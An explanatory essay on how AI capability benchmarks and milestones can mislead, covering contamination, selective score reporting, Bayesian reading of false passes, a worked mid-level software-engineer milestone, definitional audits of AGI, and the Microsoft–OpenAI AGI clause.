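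Over several years, a whole field's techniques can also come to suit a popular benchmark, because researchers keep the ones that raise scores on it. *Measuring what Matters* compares this to reusing the same validation data too often.

Developers also choose which scores to publish. OpenAI's launch post for Astra gives the best score at any level of reasoning effort. On ARC-AGI-3 that was 99.9%, compared with 98.6% at maximum effort. That difference is small, but in the standard harness the best score was 45 points higher than the score at low effort.

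TNW reports that *Fortune* compared archived copies of that post and found that five figures had changed after publication. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy use the term "benchmaxxing" for a company rerunning its tests under different conditions until the number improves. However, some of the edits favoured Anthropic's models, and Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI says scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch.

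#### Contamination

Contamination means that test questions, or very similar ones, were in the model's training data. It becomes more likely as a benchmark grows in importance, because people discuss the questions online and publish solutions. The usual sign is a drop in scores on new questions of the same kind. Models' scores dropped significantly when researchers wrote new problems like those in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

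OpenAI's own launch figures contain a more recent example. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that its models might have met some of these vulnerabilities before, so it built a second version from vulnerabilities of the previous three months:

| | Original ExploitBench | Vulnerabilities from June to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
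| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |

Both models would pass a 75% milestone on the original version, but neither would on the new one. Memory may not explain all of the difference, because the recent vulnerabilities could be harder to exploit. OpenAI deserves credit for running and publishing the check, even though it makes the company's perfect score look much less impressive.

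The effect on what a pass tells us is easy to calculate. Suppose we think there is a 20% chance that a system has some ability. Systems with the ability pass the test 90% of the time, and systems without it pass 30% of the time. After a pass, the chance that the system has the ability is

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 43%

If contamination and tuning raise the false-pass rate from 30% to 60%, the probability that a system that passes is generally capable falls to 27%, so the same test result is much weaker evidence.

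In a rule-out test, the developer has the opposite incentive, because a low score lets it avoid safeguards. A developer can get a low score without dishonesty, simply by not trying very hard. The first Remote Labor Index results, which were produced with a one-hour limit and missing software, show that even testers without this incentive can easily understate what a system can do.

Training for a test isn't always bad. A student who prepares for a broad and fair exam learns the subject, because that is the easiest way to pass. Goodhart's law does the most damage when there is an easier way, such as memorizing the answers or fooling the judge.

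### The case for taking scores seriously

The scores discussed above are much better at ranking systems than at measuring how much each one can do. Across the 18 systems that Zhou and colleagues tested, the correlation between scores with the full procedure and scores with only the goal and data was about 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. Someone who saw only the scores with the full procedure would greatly overestimate what the systems could do alone, but would rank them almost correctly. The AI judge of freelance work also ranked the models nearly correctly, even though it doubled or tripled the newest ones' success rates.

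Scores on different benchmarks also tend to be correlated, which is why Epoch can summarise dozens of them in one index that tracks METR's time horizons reasonably well. Some of this correlation arises because models have been getting better at nearly everything, and any two quantities that rise over time are correlated. The 0.94 correlation isn't just an effect of time, since the systems date from about the same period, but it comes from the same 60 projects with different amounts of help.

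A threshold can still be useful if the two scores are correlated and someone works out the conversion. On the line that best fits those 18 systems, a score of 70 with full guidance corresponds to about 41 without it, so a forecaster can estimate the unguided score from the guided one. But conversions go out of date. The AI judge matched people almost exactly on the models used to adjust it, then failed to match them on the next two.

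Sceptics who dismiss a flawed score can miss a real change. Suppose someone had ignored Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 as an artefact of the harness. She would have been right about the comparison and wrong about the model, which went from its predecessor's 7.8% to 62.7% with the harness held constant. The perfect score on ExploitBench even hides most of the progress. Astra looks about a quarter better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the original, where it has hit the ceiling, but seven times better on the recent vulnerabilities. (TNW notes that OpenAI's post later showed 11.5% for Sol instead of 5.5%, at a level of reasoning effort that OpenAI doesn't sell, and even then Astra would be more than three times better.)

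Low scores have also misled people. After the first Remote Labor Index results, United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* said that AI agents failed at 97% of real remote work, and that anyone who expected AI to be outcompeting people at digital work by now would be wrong. This was a fair description of late 2025, but about a year later the best system was completing 41% of the same kind of project.

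The designers of a test can make this mistake too. Before ARC-AGI-3 came out, ARC Prize expected that AI might solve the games but would need many more moves than people, so the number of moves would still distinguish the two. It therefore tested about 500 members of the public and recorded their moves as well as their success. With the provider's harness, Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average.

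## How can a milestone be written so that passing it is informative?

A pass is informative if a system without the ability would probably have failed, but people often word milestones so that a fluke can satisfy them. "An AI writes a published book" was met in 1984, when a publisher brought out a book of odd prose by a computer program called Racter. The book drew interest mainly because a program had written it. "An AI contributes to open-source software without supervision" has the same flaw, because a program that corrects spelling mistakes in comments could do it.

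The rest of this section builds a stricter milestone for the claim that AI can do a mid-level software engineer's job. The numbers are illustrative.

### A worked example

*Measuring what Matters* recommends starting with a precise definition that states what it leaves out. The target claim here is that, for three months, the system does the work a company would give an engineer with three to six years' experience. The system must meet the standard the team accepts from such engineers, without costing more or needing more help from colleagues. The work includes repairing and extending existing software, as well as asking for missing information. It doesn't include managing people or designing large systems from scratch, so a pass wouldn't show that AI can replace senior engineers.

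No single test covers all of this, so the milestone uses two with different weaknesses.

In the ticket test, 200 software teams each supply five new tickets (requests for a repair or a feature) from their private code. The system and one of the team's engineers work on each ticket separately, and reviewers judge both versions without knowing which is which. The system and the engineer may each revise once after comments. The system can't have memorised the answers, because the tickets are new. But the test doesn't measure whether it can remember a decision from two months ago or cope with a change of plan.

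In the trial job, the system fills a vacant post in each of 40 teams for three months. Each manager then gets the money for one post and chooses whether to keep the system or hire an engineer. This tests how well the system handles long projects and changing instructions, but the managers know the system is an AI, and friendly colleagues may do part of its work. The teams therefore record how many hours they spend helping it, and the milestone caps those hours at the amount of help a new engineer would get.

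*Measuring what Matters* also advises designers to keep unrelated difficulties out of a test. GSM8K was meant to measure reasoning, but its problems also require arithmetic, so its creators gave their own model a calculator. The review suggests building this help into the benchmark by letting every model answer with an expression that the scoring program evaluates. In the trial job, a system might similarly fail because nobody gave it access to the company's chat. Testers should check access beforehand and sort failures by cause afterwards.

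#### Thresholds and test conditions

Suppose reviewers accept 70% of the engineers' work on the tickets. The milestone allows the system's true acceptance rate to be up to 5 points lower. For someone who does 20 tickets a month, a 5-point gap means one more rejection, which might take the team an hour or two to handle.

With 1,000 tickets, the standard error of the difference between the two rates is

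√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 1,000 + 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 1,000) = 0.0205, or 2.05 points

To be 95% confident that the true gap is below 5 points, testers need a measured gap of at most 1.6 points (5 − 1.645 × 2.05). A system exactly as good as the engineers would pass 79% of the time, and one exactly 5 points worse would pass 5% of the time. This calculation treats the tickets as independent. Tickets from the same team are somewhat alike, but with five per team, the correlation that Qiu measured on SWE-bench Verified would increase the standard error by only about 8%.

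For the trial job, suppose companies keep 90% of new engineers after three months. The system passes if at least 32 of the 40 managers keep it. It would pass 98% of the time if each manager had a 90% chance of keeping it, and 11% of the time if that chance were 70%.

| Condition | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | At most $15,000 a month, including tools | An engineer costs the company this much |
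| Harness | One that the developer sells, with no changes during the test | The claim is about what a company can buy |
| Attempts | One submission per ticket and one revision | The engineers get the same |
| Official runs | One per model, announced in advance, with every result published | Five independent runs would turn a 5% chance of a false pass into 23% |
| Engineers' tools | Whatever they normally use, including AI | The company has to choose between the system and an engineer with these tools |

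#### What would count against the claim?

The testers should also decide in advance which results would show that the system can't do the job. One is a gap of more than 8.4 points on the tickets, which would make them 95% confident that the true gap is above 5. Another is that fewer than 24 of the 40 managers keep the system. A result between these and a pass would leave the question open.

They should also give the tests to older models that clearly can't do the job. If these models pass, the tests are at fault. Their pass rate is an estimate of the false-pass rate, just as the pass rate of qualified engineers is an estimate of how often capable candidates pass. But the estimate may be too low for newer models, which can wrongly pass tests that older models fail, as happened with the AI judge of freelance work.

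### How much should a pass change our minds?

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds:

odds after a pass = odds before × (true-pass rate ÷ false-pass rate)

Suppose we think there is a 20% chance that a system can do the job, which is odds of 0.25, and that the true-pass rate is 80%, about the same as on the ticket test. If the false-pass rate is 5%, a pass raises the odds to 0.25 × (0.8 ÷ 0.05) = 4, a probability of 80%. If the false-pass rate is 30%, a pass raises the odds to only 0.25 × (0.8 ÷ 0.3) = 0.67, a probability of 40%.

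The 5% would be about right for the ticket test if noise were its only problem. The 30% is more realistic if some systems can write acceptable changes but couldn't hold the job.

| Belief before the test | After a pass (5% false passes) | After a pass (30% false passes) | After a failure (5% false passes) | After a failure (30% false passes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46% | 12% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
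| 20% | 80% | 40% | 5% | 7% |
| 50% | 94% | 73% | 17% | 22% |

The false-pass rate strongly affects how much we learn from a pass but barely affects what we learn from a failure. A designer who wants passes to be convincing should therefore focus on reducing false passes. With a false-pass rate of 30%, even if every capable system passes the test, a pass raises the probability that a system is capable from 20% to only 45%.

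Someone who thinks 5% and 30% are equally likely to be the true false-pass rate should use their average, 17.5%. A pass then raises a 20% belief to 53%, which is lower than the 60% she would get by averaging the beliefs that the two rates give separately.

### One cut-off, a band or several tests?

A single cut-off can pass one result and fail another that is nearly identical. On the ticket test, a gap of 1.6 points passes and a gap of 1.7 fails, and a system exactly as good as the engineers would fail 21% of the time. Adding the 8.4-point limit creates three bands: at the engineers' level, unclear, and below their level. The same system would then be in the top band 79% of the time and almost always in the unclear band otherwise.

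Bands are less useful for a forecast or a contract, which usually needs a yes-or-no answer. A developer whose model is in the middle band is also likely to announce that it is "approaching" the milestone. It helps to decide in advance what happens after an unclear result, such as a test on another 1,000 tickets, with a stricter cut-off because the system is getting a second chance. If the milestone triggers a safeguard, an unclear result should count as a pass.

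Requiring a system to pass several tests reduces false passes but also fails more of the systems that are capable. If each test passes 80% of capable systems and 30% of the others, and the errors are independent, then requiring two tests passes 64% of capable systems and 9% of the others.

| Rule | Capable systems that pass | Other systems that pass | Belief after a pass, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
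| One test | 80% | 30% | 40% |
| Both of two tests | 64% | 9% | 64% |
| All three tests | 51% | 3% | 83% |
| At least two of three | 90% | 22% | 51% |
| At least one of three | 99% | 66% | 27% |

A public claim that a system has reached a milestone should usually require it to pass all the tests, even though nearly half of capable systems would fail at least one of three. A safeguard should apply when a system passes any one test, because that rule misses almost no capable systems. Requiring at least two passes out of three is a good compromise, since it wrongly passes fewer incapable systems and misses fewer capable ones than a single test does.

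These benefits depend on the tests giving false passes for different reasons. Suppose half of each test's false passes have a common cause, for example because reviewers and managers are all impressed by neat, confident work. With two tests, the false-pass rate is then 18% and the belief after a pass is 48%. With three, the figures are 15% and 45%. The third test makes a pass slightly less informative because it hardly reduces false passes but still fails some capable systems.

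The software engineer milestone does better because almost every capable system passes the trial job. About 77% of capable systems would pass both tests, compared with 79% for the ticket test alone. If systems that aren't capable pass the ticket test 30% of the time and the trial job 11% of the time, and the errors are independent, only about 3% pass both. Passing both then raises the estimated probability that a system is capable from 20% to 85%.

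### Who decides?

Even a carefully designed milestone depends on who writes the rules and who declares a pass. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, proposes a framework called DAF-AGI that evaluates definitions of AGI instead of AI systems. It rates each definition as low, partial or high on five criteria:

- Testability: independent judges could apply the definition and agree on the result.
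- Generality: it requires either a broad set of abilities chosen in advance or success on unfamiliar kinds of task.
- Autonomy: it states whether the system has to set its own goals. Either answer is acceptable, but silence is not.
- Comparison: it specifies the standard to meet, such as which people the system has to match and at what.
- Stability: changes to the definition apply only to future results, and old results can still be interpreted.

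The framework has no total score, because a total would hide the disagreements the framework is meant to expose. A separate audit covers who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies a pass, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may revise the rule. Aguilera Briones doesn't score the audit, since a definition isn't false just because its author benefits from it.

He applies the framework to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The ratings in the table follow the order of the criteria above (H is high, P is partial and L is low).

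| Kind of definition | Example he rates | Ratings | Is the claim established? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | A typical version he wrote himself | P L L L L | Yes, if people accept the chosen tasks as broad enough |
| Economic | OpenAI's Charter | P P P P P | Undecided without evidence that AI replaces workers |
| Levels | Google DeepMind's levels of AGI | P H H P P | No, the systems were only at the "Emerging" level |
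| Psychometric | Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities | H H P H P | No, long-term memory was far too weak |
| Learning new skills | The ARC-AGI benchmarks | H H P H P | No, the best 2025 competition entry scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 |
| Sceptical | The view that no single definition is possible | L, others not rated | It rejects the question |

The claim seems convincing partly because "a well-educated adult" can mean two things. A performance definition lets someone choose tasks on which AI beats such a person, while the psychometric definition requires AI to match the person across all ten abilities. Aguilera Briones concludes that nobody can settle whether the claim is true or false until its supporters choose a definition, the tasks and a way of certifying the result.

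The verdicts are based on evidence from 2024 and 2025, so they don't apply to today's systems. The verdict on learning new skills is the most out of date, given GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3.

Aguilera Briones acknowledges that he chose the definitions, scored them and ran the demonstration himself, and that his wider research programme would benefit if governments adopted his policy proposals. Nobody has checked whether other people would give the same ratings. The ratings are therefore one person's judgments, but the audit questions are useful even to someone who disagrees with every rating. The same questions would apply to a forecast or a safeguard, although he says the criteria would need different weights there.

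The audit quickly shows the weakness of a milestone such as OpenAI's "automated research intern", which OpenAI defined, measured and announced itself. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue for outside auditors with access to confidential information. Although they are concerned with safety and security, several of their proposals would suit capability milestones too:

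- Auditors choose their own measures and criteria instead of just checking the company's.
- Standard contracts stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor.
- People wait for a set period before moving between an auditor and an AI company.
- A finding states the assumptions it depends on and lapses automatically when they no longer hold.

The last proposal would be useful for the software engineer milestone, because a system that passes with one harness and at one price may no longer pass after the developer changes either. Some of the contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and could gain from more auditing. DAF-AGI's audit would record this kind of interest.

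### When the definition carries money

For years, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. The companies' 2019 contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman. The contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). This definition doesn't list the work, set a threshold for "most" or specify a test. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft reportedly worried OpenAI would declare it prematurely.

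A later agreement reportedly added a profit threshold. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a report in The Information that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

Profit is much easier to measure than general intelligence but is a poor proxy for it. A company could earn $100 billion from a narrow product with few competitors. It could also build an AGI and earn little because rivals had one too and drove prices down. The condition also concerned the *ability* to generate the profits, so the two companies could still have argued about a forecast. The condition makes more sense as a contract term, because it protects investors from losing their rights before they have had their return.

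In October 2025 the companies changed who decides. Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. A good deal depended on the panel:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and to offering its models to developers through Azure, lasted until AGI.
- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods lasted until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

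Microsoft's rights to models and products no longer depended on the verdict. They ran through 2032 and included models built after AGI.

If OpenAI had revenue of $50 billion a year and paid Microsoft 20% of it, getting the panel's verdict a year earlier would save OpenAI about $10 billion. The panel was an improvement, because the company that gained from a pass could no longer certify it alone. But The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* points out that the companies hadn't said who would be on the panel, what criteria it would use or what AGI meant. Even if an independent judge is fair, outsiders can't predict or check its verdict without a published rule.

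The companies then removed most of what depended on it. Microsoft (2026) announced in April that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Willison infers that the AGI clause no longer applies. This is reasonable, though Aguilera Briones notes that the public documents don't give the companies' reasons or show whether the panel still has a role.

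Fixed dates and a cap are a sensible replacement, since both companies can verify that a date such as the end of 2030 has passed. Some others who rely on a definition of AGI can't renegotiate it. For example, a government that writes a company's definition into its rules has no say when the company changes it.

### When is a revision a correction?

People have to revise milestones because tests turn out to contain mistakes and systems pass them in unexpected ways. A revision is an evasion if someone makes it to get a particular verdict. Motives are hard to prove, so it is more useful to look at how the person makes the change.

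A developer who looks for faulty problems only among a system's failures can bias the score, even if every problem removed really is faulty. Suppose a system passes 88 of 100 problems and needs 90%. The developer reviews the 12 failures and removes four faulty problems. The score becomes 88 ÷ 96, or 92%, and the system passes. If the developer had also reviewed the 88 passes, it might have found nine in which a lenient test had accepted bad work. Counting those as failures would have lowered the score to 79 ÷ 96, or 82%, and the system would have failed. A fair audit has to cover both passes and failures, preferably with reviewers who don't know which are which.

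Under Aguilera Briones's stability criterion, a new rule should also have a version number and apply only to future results. He praises the replacement of ARC-AGI-1 with the harder ARC-AGI-2 as public, well explained and forward-looking, but rates stability as only partial because scores on the two versions aren't comparable. Even a legitimate revision can therefore interrupt the record of progress. Testing several systems on both versions would help relate the old scores to the new ones.

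Anthropic's switch from a threshold about entry-level researchers to one about its whole research staff is harder to judge. The new threshold may be a better guide to danger, but anyone who raises a threshold as systems approach it should keep publishing whether they meet the old one, so that readers can see whether the change affected the result.

A forecaster such as Kokotajlo can revise an estimate as he learns more, but a company has little excuse for announcing a target without defining it. The Decoder reports that Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, want to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and will "define what that means" at that point. If they wait until then to define it, no result could show that OpenAI had missed its target.

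Sceptics can evade a result too, by raising the threshold each time a system passes it. They are right to reject a pass if the system had memorised the answers, but before the next system takes the test, they should say which result would change their minds.

A milestone can also change without anyone rewriting it. As AI takes over the easier tickets, mid-level engineers are left with the harder ones, so "a mid-level engineer's job" may be more difficult in 2028 than it was in 2026. To keep the original claim testable, testers could record the mix of work in 2026 and choose new tickets to match it. They could also test the job as it is in 2028, but that would be a new milestone and should have a new name.

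If a flaw in the test comes to light after a system has passed, the record should still show that the system passed that version on that date. Only the strength of the pass as evidence changes. If the false-pass rate turns out to be 30% instead of 5%, someone whose belief was 20% before the test should lower it from 80% to 40%, which is still double where she started.
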